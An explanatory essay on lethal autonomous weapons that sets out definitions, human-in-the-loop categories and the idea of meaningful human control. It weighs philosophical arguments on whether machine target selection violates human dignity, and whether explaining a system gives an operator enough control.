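# Human dignity, human control of lethal weapons, and whether explaining a system is enough

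## The weapons, the two questions and the terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after a person activates it. Campaigners call such weapons killer robots, and diplomats at the UN call them lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. States have argued about them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews reported that in November 2026 the states gave their expert group another two years and left open whether any new rules would be legally binding. Two questions recur in the debate. Does human dignity forbid these weapons unless a person keeps meaningful control? And does being able to understand and explain how the system behaved give an operator that control?

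The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to strengthen the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons by what they do. Under the test in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, its sensor readings trigger force based on a general description of a target, without a person intervening. By that test, a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, though it may contain no software. Some ship-defence guns also meet the test, as do some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they detect something to hit. A remotely piloted drone does not meet it if the crew makes every targeting decision. A missile that only steers itself onto a target somebody has already picked does not meet it either, and neither does a program that only advises a commander.

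The US Department of Defense's definition, in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), is close to this one, but official definitions vary between governments. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) found that these definitions stress different aspects of the weapons and so lead to different ways of handling the ethical and legal problems.

### One attack, from activation to impact

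Suppose a commander attacks enemy air-defence radars with a loitering munition such as the Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s.

Before launch, engineers write the target profile, which the British NGO Article 36 defines in *Target profiles* (2020) as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. Here the profile is a certain kind of radar signal. The commander chooses the area and hours of operation and judges whether the attack is lawful. An operator then makes the last human decision the attack requires, which is to launch the munition.

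After launch, the munition's sensors pick up signals from the surroundings (in other weapons they measure heat, shape, speed, weight or sound), and its software compares each signal with the profile. When one matches, the munition turns towards the source, dives and explodes. The commander approved strikes on a type of object, within an area, for a period of time, but nobody approved the destruction of that particular radar. The ICRC observes that users of such weapons "do not choose, and likely will not know" which person or object will trigger a strike, exactly when and where it will happen, or who else it will hit. ICRC (2026) includes the same point in its short description of the weapons. If the enemy has moved the radar next to a clinic since the launch, the munition will still dive unless its designers gave it a way to detect the clinic or somebody can still call it off.

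People disagree about whether the machine "decides" anything here. The ICRC objects to the word because a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. That seems right about responsibility, but it is still true that no person picked this target, and people argue about this narrower fact. Saying that a weapon "selects" a target means only that a sensor reading matched a profile.

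The critical functions of a weapon are selecting a target and using force against it. Some writers and recent negotiating texts also include identifying the target. A drone can take off and navigate by itself without being an autonomous weapon, because neither ability determines what it will hit.

The law that governs the attack is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, and three of its rules matter most here:

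- Distinction: attackers must tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They may not attack soldiers who are surrendering or whom wounds have put out of the fight.
- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm to be expected from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
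- Precautions: those who plan or carry out an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm down, and must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack if the target proves not to be military or the harm looks excessive.

All three rules require judgements about particular circumstances. With the radar-hunting munition, the commander must make those judgements at activation, for every strike that might follow, before anyone knows the circumstances of each strike.

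### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often sort weapons by where the human stands relative to a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person chooses or approves the target. The Reaper drone, as British forces flew it, is an example. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) reproduces a government statement to parliament that all use of the Reaper's weapons depended on commands from the flight crew. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The usual example is Phalanx, a gun system that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. With the human out of the loop, the weapon completes the attack unsupervised after launch, as the Harpy can.

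These categories are loose enough that the same gun can fit two of them. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) places Phalanx out of the loop, along with Israel's Iron Dome, because a human's ability to monitor and react is so poor compared with the machine's. The ICRC counts close-in guns of this type among the systems that a human supervises and can suspend. Both descriptions are fair, because the operator has a switch but may have only seconds to use it.

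The Pentagon uses its own categories. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates "semi-autonomous" with in the loop and "operator-supervised" with on the loop. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. In a hard case from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks, it is unclear whether any person selected those tanks. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review the directive within 90 days.

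The human's role depends on orders as well as engineering. Anduril, an American defence company, makes Altius drones that can carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The maker of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone describes it as a weapon that a human operates, but a 2021 UN report on the war in Libya described attacks with no data link between operator and drone, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The maker disputes this. According to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried in June 2026 as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revised American targeting doctrine foresees a move from a human in the loop to systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational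 decisions.

### Meaningful human control, and dignity

Having a human in the loop guarantees little, so critics of these weapons looked for a stronger standard. In 2011 a British Ministry of Defence doctrine note described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and held that this could be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL. In March 2013 a defence minister assured the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. The following month, the NGO Article 36 pointed out the tension between these positions. Someone sets some parameters for even the most independent weapon imaginable, so a promise of "human control" with no further content rules out nothing. Article 36 called instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three minimum requirements. The people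 responsible must have adequate information, including why any specific object was identified as a target; a human must take a positive action to start the attack; and the people responsible must be accountable for the outcome.

Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* made the reasoning behind the phrase explicit in 2016, deriving the requirement from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, so some control is necessary. The second is that a human who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them to, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not substantively exercise control, so the control must also be meaningful.

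The first premise describes a widespread attitude but doesn't explain it. Dignity is one possible reason for the attitude, and the risk to civilians is another. Under the second premise, understanding is necessary for control. It doesn't follow that understanding is enough, just as being able to see is necessary for driving a car but not enough.

Article 36 (2016) acknowledges that "meaningful" is mainly a placeholder for negotiators to define, and that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would need defining too. Its proposed elements of control are predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings; timely human judgement with a chance to intervene; and accountability. It adds that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer operation means less control, because more can change that the commander didn't foresee.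 It is also unclear what the human is supposed to control. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people often drop the words "over individual attacks" as the phrase spreads, so some now mean control over weapon systems and others mean control over the critical functions.

Human dignity, the other term in the first question, is the worth each person has as a person, which limits how others may treat them whatever the benefit. It is separate from how well someone's life goes. A surgeon who lets students practise on an anaesthetised patient without permission may leave the patient no worse off, and may train better doctors, but most people would still think the surgeon had wronged the patient. Similarly, people who oppose autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity can accept that a machine might kill fewer civilians than a frightened young soldier would, and still object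 to the machine. Lower casualty figures therefore don't refute their argument, but they must explain what is wrong with being killed by an autonomous weapon that is not equally wrong with being killed by an artillery shell.

### Four things "explaining the system" can mean

The second question is harder to pin down because people use "explain" for at least four different things.

Prior understanding means that the user knows, before an attack, what the system can do, where it fails and what effects to expect. The ICRC says the user has to know what the sensors measure and how, what the target profile contains, whether darkness or weather degrades performance, and how the system reacts when an enemy tries to deceive it.

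An explanation during the attack is one the system displays while a person can still act on it, for example the features that led the software to flag a vehicle as a tank. Article 36 had this in mind when it asked for information on why an object has come up as a target. The explanation helps only if somebody is there to read it and has the time and means to refuse, so it is no use once a Harpy has been launched with nobody supervising it.

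After-the-fact explanation is the account an operator gives once the system has acted. It can help a court or commander assign responsibility, a task that Roff and Moyes place under accountability. The operator's account may be sincere but wrong, because someone who has watched a machine act can usually think of a plausible reason for what it did.

Engineers can also reconstruct an event from logs, test data and the software itself, perhaps weeks later and in another country. Explainability and traceability make this possible. Explainability lets people find out why the system produced a given output, and traceability lets them reconstruct its data, design choices and actions from records. Because both are properties of the machine and its records, a weapon can be fully explainable and traceable even if the soldier who launched it has no idea how it works.

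The differences in timing matter most. Understanding the system beforehand can lead a commander not to launch, and an explanation on the screen can lead an operator to stop a strike that is under way. An operator's later account or an engineer's report comes too late to help the people the weapon hit, though either may prevent the next mistake. So an operator may be able to explain what the system did even when nobody could have changed it.

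### Why the two questions are separate

Someone may answer either question yes or no without settling the other. One person may believe that dignity requires human control of these weapons, and that a well-trained operator with a transparent weapon has enough control to meet that requirement. Another may agree about dignity but argue that understanding a weapon doesn't give the operator control of it, just as understanding the weather doesn't give anyone control of the weather. A third may think the dignity argument is confused, want human control only to protect civilians, and hold that understanding the weapon provides it. A fourth may also reject the dignity argument but insist that the operator needs a working veto as well as understanding.

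The ICRC's 2025 paper shows the separation in practice. It leaves ethical concerns outside its scope and argues from IHL alone, so someone who thinks dignity has no bearing on weapons could accept every step. The paper says that using a weapon whose effects the user cannot sufficiently "understand, predict and explain" is tantamount to blind firing. It does not treat understanding as sufficient, and also calls for limits on the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the number of strikes.

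The two questions also need different evidence. The question about dignity depends mostly on philosophical argument, because no measurement can show what dignity forbids. Argument can show that a principle which condemns autonomous weapons would also condemn ordinary ones, but it can't show how operators behave. Treaties and negotiated texts show what states have accepted, or nearly accepted, but not whether it is right, and vague wording can hide a disagreement. Experiments are more useful for the question about explanation. Researchers can test whether people who see a machine's reasons catch more of its errors, or whether they accept its output anyway and overlook the evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. But lives aren't at stake in a laboratory, and investigations of systems in use are needed to establish how much time and information real operators had, often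 from incomplete or disputed records. Surveys measure what the public, soldiers and experts believe. Those beliefs have some legal relevance because of the Martens clause, under which people not covered by any treaty are still protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Majority opposition to a weapon is evidence about that conscience, but much weaker evidence that the weapon violates anyone's dignity.

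## Arguments that a machine's choice to kill violates dignity

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who had earlier reported to the UN on unlawful killings, asks whether weapons can select people as targets and whether they should. The first question is whether a machine can tell soldiers from civilians, and weigh the harm to civilians, at least as well as people do. Heyns thought machines could do this only in limited cases and expected the number of cases to grow. The second question assumes that the machine judges correctly, so the person it kills is either a lawful target under the law of armed conflict or a bystander whose death that law permits. Heyns argues that permission to kill this person doesn't include permission to let a machine choose them.

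Arguments from dignity concern whether a machine should make the choice to kill, so they are easier to examine in a case where nothing goes wrong. Suppose a loitering munition circles over a front line, and its target profile covers anyone who carries a rifle and wears a certain uniform inside a marked area. A sentry climbs out of a dugout and matches the profile. He is a combatant, he isn't wounded or surrendering, there are no civilians nearby, and the munition kills him instantly. An enemy rifleman could lawfully have shot him at the same moment. If being killed by the munition wronged the sentry in a way that being shot by the rifleman would not have, the difference must lie in how the munition came to strike him.

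### The person as an object

The most common attempt to say what the wrong is goes like this:

1. Dignity forbids treating a person merely as an object.
2. A machine that selects a person by matching sensor readings to a profile registers only an object with certain features.
3. Someone who sends out such a machine to kill people treats those people merely as objects.
4. So sending it out violates their dignity.

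Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn published a short version of this argument in 2013. They accept that machines sometimes kill people by accident, but they object to programming a robot to kill a human, which they say "is to treat a rational being as if it were merely an object". Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat writing in her own name, quotes the passage in a critical 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog. Perišić (2025), in *Killed by Robot or Human*, reports that Johnson and Axinn compare these weapons to a mousetrap, which kills whatever has certain characteristics and behaves in a certain way.

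Heyns likewise writes that the weapon's calculations turn people into the zeros and ones of digital code, and that each death becomes indistinguishable from those of everyone else who happened to be in range. He contrasts this with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that human rights entitle everyone to "equal concern and respect". Heyns takes this idea to mean that others must take each of us seriously as a separate and irreplaceable individual.

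The argument needs premise 3, which is easy to overlook. A mousetrap doesn't insult the mouse, because it has no attitude to the mouse, and the munition has no attitude to the sentry either. Only people can owe him respect. So if somebody has wronged him, it must be the commander who launched the munition, or the people who designed it and approved its use. Do they treat him as an object by using a device that can't register him as anything else?

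Pop asks what Kant's philosophy adds to the dignity argument. Kant holds that people have dignity because they can recognise universal moral principles and act on them. He calls this capacity autonomy and says it gives each person an inner worth that has no price. Pop supposes that autonomy is the source of our worth. Killing the sentry would then be incompatible with the value of autonomy, because it ends his ability to make his own choices. But a rifle, a drone or a long-range missile would end that ability just as thoroughly. Pop can't see what makes autonomous weapons especially bad in this respect, and says she found no satisfactory explanation in the literature.

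This shows that the argument can't rest on what death does to the sentry, but it may not defeat an argument about how other people treat him. Pop points out that Kant meant something different by autonomy from the freedom to make one's own choices, yet she tests the argument using roughly that freedom. On that test, only damage to the victim's agency can count against a weapon, and every weapon does that damage. A Kantian can answer that a person may wrong somebody without damaging their agency, as in the case of the surgeon and the anaesthetised patient. The objection would then depend on whether the people who kill the sentry take any account of him as a person.

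Defenders of this reply must now identify an attitude that soldiers who kill lawfully usually have towards their victims and that users of autonomous weapons lack. Matching a person to a description can't be the difference, because a rifleman also identifies his target by rifle, uniform and location, as the weapon does. Heyns suggests that a soldier's presence, often at some risk to himself, shows that the emergency is real and that he values life. But he grants that any unmanned system weakens this sign of respect, so his argument would also count against a drone whose crew makes every decision from another continent.

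Pop considers whether a different idea of dignity would support the argument better. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron treats dignity as a rank, and says we now try to give every human being the respect that people once reserved for the nobility. On this view, it may be an affront for something of lower rank to kill a human. This argument at least singles out machines, but Pop finds it odd because it implies that a bacterium or a virus violates the dignity of the people it kills. She also notes that campaigners against these weapons usually rely on the Kantian idea, and that anyone using the rank argument would have to explain why an artificially intelligent machine must rank below us.

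One possible answer to the problem about bacteria is that a bacterium infects people without anybody sending it, whereas a person who deliberately sets a lower creature on somebody may be adding an insult. Roman authorities threw condemned prisoners to wild animals in front of a crowd, partly to degrade them. But the commander who launches the munition intends no insult, and may have chosen it because it was the most accurate weapon available.

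Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, doubts that the means of death changes the victim's dignity. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, summarises his position and describes him as the main critic of this use of the concept. Birnbacher ties dignity to a short list of each individual's basic rights: not to suffer severe humiliation or public contempt, to have a minimum of freedom, to receive help in severe need, to have a minimum quality of life and relief from suffering, and not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends. He asks which of these rights an autonomous weapon violates, and he doesn't accept that being killed by a machine is in itself demeaning. He treats the fear and suffering that the weapons cause as a separate matter. Perišić quotes a cruder objection, that "when you are dead, you are dead".

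Perišić answers that the law does restrict how people may be killed, and even how others may treat their bodies afterwards. The rules about bodies are a good counterexample to the crude objection, because most people think that mutilating a corpse wrongs the person who died, even though the corpse feels nothing. Heyns observes that international standards rule out some methods of execution, such as stoning and beheading, even where the death penalty itself is legal. He concedes in the same note that this comparison is imperfect. The same rocket kills in the same way whether a person or a computer picked the target. So people can be wronged without feeling it, but nobody has yet shown that this happens to the sentry. If something is wrong with his death, it seems to be that nobody thought about whether he should die.

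### A decision by someone who understands it

The philosopher Peter Asaro makes that the centre of his case. In a 2012 article he argued that taking a human life requires an informed and considered human judgement, and that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to a machine. Heyns takes up the argument and adds a point about authority, namely that nobody can delegate a power they don't have. Humans have no authority to kill without applying their minds, so they can't hand such an authority to a machine. Set out in steps, the argument is:

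1. Killing a person is justified only if someone who can grasp what a death means has considered the reasons for it and can answer for them.
2. A machine can neither grasp what a death means nor answer for anything.
3. When a machine selects the target, nobody else considers the reasons for killing that person.
4. So the killing is unjustified, even if a human could lawfully have done it.

Asaro also makes a more practical argument, which is easy to confuse with the claim about authority. He says the rules of war need interpretation in a way that the rules of chess do not. His example, as Sharkey reports it, is the ICRC's guidance on when a civilian becomes a lawful target. The civilian's actions must do enough harm and do it directly, and the civilian must intend them to support one side against the other. A programmer can't easily turn these tests into unambiguous instructions. This is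 a reason to doubt today's machines, but a better machine could overcome the difficulty, whereas the claim about authority is supposed to apply however good the machine is.

Heyns imagines a computer that rules on cases so much like a human judge that lawyers can't tell the difference. He suggests that we would still refuse to let it dispense justice, especially in criminal cases. Judges may use computers to inform themselves, but a person has to make the final decision. Software in self-driving cars may one day have to "choose" between two pedestrians, but Heyns doesn't consider this a counterexample, because the cars' designers are trying to avoid harm, while weapons designers are trying to inflict it.

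Others put the requirement in terms of respect. Heyns cites Thomas Nagel, who wrote during the Vietnam War that battlefield violence is justifiable only if it remains a relationship between persons. The philosopher Robert Sparrow developed this idea in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He argued that if killing an enemy can be compatible with respecting him, it is because one person is dealing with another. When a robot picks the target, there may be no person on the attacking side.

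By an "arbitrary" killing, Heyns means one that no person has deliberated about, so even a perfectly regular process can be arbitrary. He considers the objection that a computer would be the least arbitrary killer imaginable because it applies the same test to everyone. He replies that war seldom presents the same situation twice, so a consistent rule may be too blunt for the cases it covers, and he adds that genocide can be consistent too.

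A more serious objection is that human soldiers often fail the test in premise 1. Some fire at movement in the dark before they have had time to think, and others are glad to kill because they hate the enemy. Heyns himself calls human compliance with the law of war appallingly low. He answers that some humans lack any sense of what a life is worth, but machines by their nature can never have one. We could add that a standard still applies when people break it. A soldier who kills without thinking could have thought first, and others can blame him for not doing so, whereas it makes no sense to blame a munition.

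That helps to defend the standard, but it raises a problem about the victims. Suppose the rifleman shoots the sentry out of pure hatred, without considering whether the shot is necessary. If this killing violates the sentry's dignity as much as the munition would, the argument condemns a great deal of ordinary lawful killing as well as autonomous weapons. If the shot is acceptable because the rifleman could have reflected, it is hard to see what the sentry gains from a capacity that the rifleman never used.

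Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, dispute premise 3 instead, even though they too oppose autonomous weapons without human control. People programmed and deployed the weapon. If they set it up to make only lawful attacks on legitimate targets, how does their decision differ morally from that of a soldier in a trench? The difference shrinks further when the soldier is firing at coordinates that a distant headquarters sent, perhaps with the help of its own AI system. In the sentry's case, the commander knew that people would die, had reasons for killing them and can be asked to defend those reasons.

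Heyns replies that the commander decided too early and too generally. He compares the commander to a legislature that makes the death penalty mandatory for everyone who meets certain criteria. Many lawyers think such laws violate the right to life, because no judge can consider whether the particular defendant should die. He draws a similar lesson from a 2006 German ruling against a law that let a minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. In each case, someone decides in advance, for a hypothetical situation, that a certain category of people may die.

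The comparison with the death penalty is weaker than it looks. A court considers what a defendant did and what punishment he deserves. The sentry isn't being killed for anything he did, and Heyns acknowledges that commanders may target people by category, without identifying individuals who pose an immediate threat. That leaves less to consider about each individual, though it still matters whether the sentry has begun to surrender, or whether killing him now serves any purpose. But Heyns asks only that someone in the chain of decisions deliberate and "sign off" on the force, and he says this needn't happen for every release. Given that concession, his argument is no longer an objection to every weapon that picks its own targets, only to those whose users made up their minds too long beforehand or with too little idea of whom they would kill.

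The last part of premise 1, answering for the reasons, raises a separate problem. The commander can say why he launched the munition, but he can't say why this sentry had to die, except that he matched. Heyns thinks that somebody must have each death on their conscience, even when the killing was legal, and Perišić concludes that the dignity of targeted people requires at least an identifiable person who is responsible. An army could meet Perišić's minimum by naming an officer for every launch, but that wouldn't meet Heyns's demand, because no rule can put a death on the conscience of an officer who may never hear about it.

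### The freedom not to shoot

George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, once had in his sights an enemy soldier who had jumped out of a trench and was running along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell was a poor shot and might well have missed, but he says he held his fire partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot "Fascists", and a man in that state was visibly a fellow creature. Shany and Shereshevsky take the story from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, which collects several others like it, and in all of them the soldier had a legal right to shoot.

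Heyns argues that force in war normally has to pass two barriers. The law must permit it, and a human being must also find it warranted in the particular case. Autonomous weapons, he argues, remove the second barrier and leave only the law. Heyns describes cases in which somebody thinks "it's lawful, but it's awful". In December 1943, for example, the German pilot Franz Stigler found a crippled American B-17 bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety so that other German forces wouldn't fire on it.

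Shany and Shereshevsky develop this into an argument about choice:

1. The laws of war permit attacks on legitimate targets but never oblige anyone to make them.
2. The freedom to hold back is part of the dignity of the person with the weapon, and the possibility that they will hold back is part of the dignity of the person they are aiming at.
3. When a fully autonomous weapon finds a target that matches, nobody is in a position to hold back.
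4. So full autonomy takes away something that dignity requires.

Premise 1 is about international law. Armies do order soldiers to fire and may punish those who refuse, and Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge how strong those pressures are. But a soldier can still refuse and accept the consequences, which is what makes conscientious refusal possible. They also worry about scale. Because the law leaves attackers free to hold back, armies use only some of the force it permits. Machines that attacked whenever they could might use all of that force, all the time, against every legitimate target.

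For premise 2, they draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who describes an autonomous person as part author of their own life. People need to feel that their lives aren't already decided, especially in matters of life and death. A soldier who can decline to fire is more than an instrument of war, and the enemy soldier can believe that his death isn't already decided. They cite Alex Leveringhaus, who wrote in 2018 that killer robots lack "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target".

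One objection is that people who are free to be merciful are also free to be cruel. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, quoted by Shany and Shereshevsky, argues that anyone who counts the times soldiers show compassion must also count the times they don't and deliberately kill civilians. Soldiers feel anger and fear as well as pity. In principle, the discretion to show mercy covers only lawful targets, so it can only spare people. But an army can't give a soldier the power to withhold a lawful shot without also giving him the power to fire an unlawful one.

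Heller's point matters a lot to Heyns's version of the argument, because Heyns predicts that lives humans would have spared will be lost. Whether human discretion saves more people than it kills is an empirical question that stories about Orwell and Stigler can't answer. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid the question by resting their case on choice itself. They think it matters that somebody could hold back, even on a whim. They claim only to have made the weapons harder to justify, and they accept that other considerations could override their argument, particularly if the machines dramatically reduced suffering.

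A defender of the weapon can say that the choice has moved to an earlier point, because the commander could have declined to launch the munition, set a narrower profile or ended the mission sooner. A good reply is that mercy often depends on noticing something. The rifleman can notice a man's trousers, which the commander can't do from a planning room hours before the man appears. Shany and Shereshevsky accordingly use "meaningful human control" in a narrow sense, which requires that an operator be able to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement.

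Their claim that the machine makes outcomes "predetermined" is less convincing, and it seems to conflict with Heyns's complaint that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable. The two are compatible if the claim is that nobody can foresee whom the weapon will kill and nobody can change the outcome when the moment comes. But then the outcome isn't fixed from the sentry's point of view, because whether he lives still depends on when he leaves the dugout. He has lost the chance that a person will look at him and decide not to kill him.

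Heyns admits that in modern war this chance is often close to zero, because the target seldom has a real opportunity to appeal to the attacker. He thinks it matters that the possibility has never quite disappeared, because people need hope, and a world in which machines hold this power would have less room for mercy. The sentry never heard the munition, so he wasn't hoping for anything when he died. The argument is therefore strongest for people who live with the prospect of such a death, or for the soldiers who lose the opportunity to refuse.

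### Whose dignity?

A 2018 report for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, which Sharkey discusses, separates the duties of the person who kills from the rights of the person who dies. Asaro's demand for human judgement mainly concerns a duty of the killer. The objection to treating people as objects rests on a right of the victim, and the argument about mercy rests on both. The distinction matters in practice because violating a victim's right gives the victim a claim, whereas a commander might breach a duty to deliberate without giving anyone in particular a claim against him.

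Birnbacher leaves combatants out, arguing that soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out of it. Perišić objects that if dignity is the intrinsic worth of every human being, soldiers have it too, and that a soldier who faces a machine is the weaker and more vulnerable party. She seems to be right. Many soldiers are conscripts with no realistic way out, and even volunteers keep some claims about how others may treat them, since torturing a professional soldier is still an attack on his dignity.

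Birnbacher thinks the strongest case for a dignity violation concerns civilians, who usually can't leave. He agrees that using these weapons against civilians treats them as a means to ends they don't share, and can deny them even a minimal quality of life. Above all, he thinks the weapons could cause dread so painful that it violates dignity as torture does. Civilians would dread them because often only one side would have them, nobody on the ground could predict or understand what they would do, and they would be poor at telling civilians from fighters. This argument differs from the three above. It would also apply to remotely controlled missiles and drones, depending on how armies used them, and it would be much weaker if the weapons became reliable enough for civilians to stop fearing them.

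Autonomous weapons may also violate the dignity of the people who use them. Heyns says that dignity includes making moral choices and being responsible for their outcomes, and that a weapon which replaces human decisions takes this away from soldiers and from the public in whose name they fight. He adds that when people keep meaningful control, autonomous weapons might enhance dignity by giving them more command over the results of their actions. This argument explains why a soldier or a citizen might object to the machines, but it gives the sentry no grounds to object on his own behalf. Anyone who makes it must also explain how a commander violates his own dignity by freely choosing a weapon.

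Some writers think autonomous weapons offend against the dignity of humanity as a whole. Heyns writes that they affect the value of human life as such and would make the world "a bleaker place". Birnbacher calls this use of the term inflationary. In his view, dignity belongs to individuals, and stretching it to cover the species, or everything immoral, robs it of any specific meaning. Sharkey finds his complaint a little contentious, since each decision handed to a machine could wrong the individual it kills, and that argument doesn't depend on the dignity of the species.

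Sharkey worries that people use the word "dignity" for too many things. We say that concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity, and we also say that nobody can take a person's dignity away. Philosophers deal with this by separating the inherent dignity that everyone always has from the social dignity that humiliation can destroy. The sentry keeps his inherent dignity whatever happens, so the most anyone can do is fail to respect it, and a sudden death on an empty field does little to harm his social dignity. Sharkey also mentions KAIST, a South Korean university that faced a boycott over its weapons research. Its president promised to do no research "counter to human dignity", which sounded good, but nobody could tell whether he was ruling out all military work or only autonomous weapons.

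Sharkey, a computer scientist who supports a ban, concludes that autonomous weapons compromise human dignity but that other weapons do too, and that appeals to dignity work best alongside other objections. She finds the argument that machines can't reliably tell civilians from combatants more convincing. Pop would stop using the word "dignity" until people agree on what it means. This criticism weakens slogans more than it weakens the arguments above, because their defenders can restate each one without the word, as a claim that may be false but isn't especially ambiguous: it is wrong to kill people one regards as mere objects, to kill them without anyone having considered the reasons, or to kill them in a way that leaves nobody free to spare them.

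### What a perfect machine would change

A machine could be perfect in two ways. It might be perfectly accurate, never attacking anyone the law protects, while understanding nothing. Or it might understand what it was doing about as well as a good human soldier does.

Perfect accuracy would remove Sharkey's preferred objection, Asaro's objection that programmers can't turn the rules of war into instructions, and one source of the dread that worries Birnbacher. It would barely affect the arguments about objects, judgement and mercy. The example of the sentry was meant to show this, because the munition made no mistake, yet those arguments were no stronger or weaker.

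The argument about mercy is a partial exception, because engineers might build restraint into the machine. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that their argument would weaken if a weapon could imitate human restraint and hold its fire when the law permitted an attack. They see few signs that states plan to build one, and they warn that a machine that imitated soldiers might also copy their fear and vengefulness. Nobody could list every situation that moves people to mercy, and no list would have included a man holding up his trousers as he ran. But a system that learned from many examples of human restraint might still spare Orwell's man. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that its restraint would still be scripted. That difference would be hard for the man himself to see, and they call the effect on this part of their argument "less clear".

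Most of these arguments would be much harder to sustain against a machine that really understood what it was doing. It would recognise the sentry as a person, so premise 2 of the argument about objects would fail. It could grasp what his death meant, and if it could also refuse to fire for reasons of its own, somebody would again be in a position to spare him. Only the demand that someone answer for the killing would clearly remain, since, as Heyns says, it is futile to jail or fine a robot. Heyns thinks no such machine is possible, because machines lack "morality and mortality" by nature, and Sharkey also doubts that there will ever be one. If they are right, the problem never arises. But anyone who would object even to a machine with full moral understanding needs a further reason why the killer must be human, and Pop suspects that this reason would be a prejudice in favour of our own species.

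## How much human control dignity would require

Someone who accepts one of the dignity arguments still has to say what armies should do differently. A demand for "meaningful human control" fits a rifleman who looks at each enemy before he fires, but it might also fit a commander who sends a munition to search a valley for an afternoon. At least three more definite rules are possible:

- The individual-target rule: a human must decide on each target before the weapon attacks it.
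- The bounded-attack rule: a human must authorise the attack and limit it to a place, a period and a type of target, but the weapon may pick targets within those limits.
- The no-people rule: nobody may aim an autonomous weapon at people, whatever limits a human has set.

The arguments about treating people as objects, about human judgement and about mercy don't all support the same rule, and each rule they do support would also forbid some weapons armies already use.

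### What each rule would forbid

*The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* recommends an early form of the individual-target rule, "machines shall not decide to kill", as the core of a treaty. The paper comes from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns against these weapons. The judgement argument supports the rule if somebody has to weigh the reasons for each attack separately. The mercy argument supports a slightly different requirement, that somebody be able to see Orwell's soldier and call off the shot. This needn't be the person who chose him as a target. A supervisor with a camera, a veto and time to use it would be enough. An officer who picks a bunker off a list of coordinates obeys the individual-target rule but doesn't meet this requirement, because the officer can't see anyone to spare.

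In one respect, the rule is stricter than dignity requires. A ship's Phalanx gun breaks the rule whenever it fires at incoming missiles by itself, but missiles have no dignity, and waiting for a person to approve each shot could get the crew killed. Anyone who derives the rule from dignity should limit it to attacks that are likely to kill people. Even then, the rule requires a decision about each target, not about each person who might be killed. A pilot who bombs a barracks has decided to attack the barracks, but has not made a separate decision about each of the forty soldiers asleep inside. A rule that required a decision about every person would forbid most bombing and shelling.

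Heyns concedes that nobody need deliberate before every release of force, which points to the bounded-attack rule. Whether that rule is enough depends on how tight the bounds are. Although Heyns doesn't put it this way, the judgement argument suggests they must be tight enough that the reasons the commander weighed are still reasons for killing the people the weapon finds. If enemy infantry are gathering in a wood to attack at dawn, the commander has a reason to kill soldiers there this morning, but not to kill whoever carries a rifle through the wood next week.

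Britain's Brimstone missile, which can search a marked box for armoured vehicles, would often pass this test. It flies only briefly, so firing it makes sense only if the aircrew have good grounds for thinking there are tanks in the box. Even so, the original version, which could only search by itself, didn't fit British rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force had it adapted so that aircrew could mark the target with a laser. A Harpy that searches a wide area for hours is a harder case. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), discuss a Dutch proposal under which commanders exercise control when they plan the attack. They think this may work for targets that planners already know about and can map, but argue that it works badly for loitering weapons because the conditions that justified the launch may change during the search.

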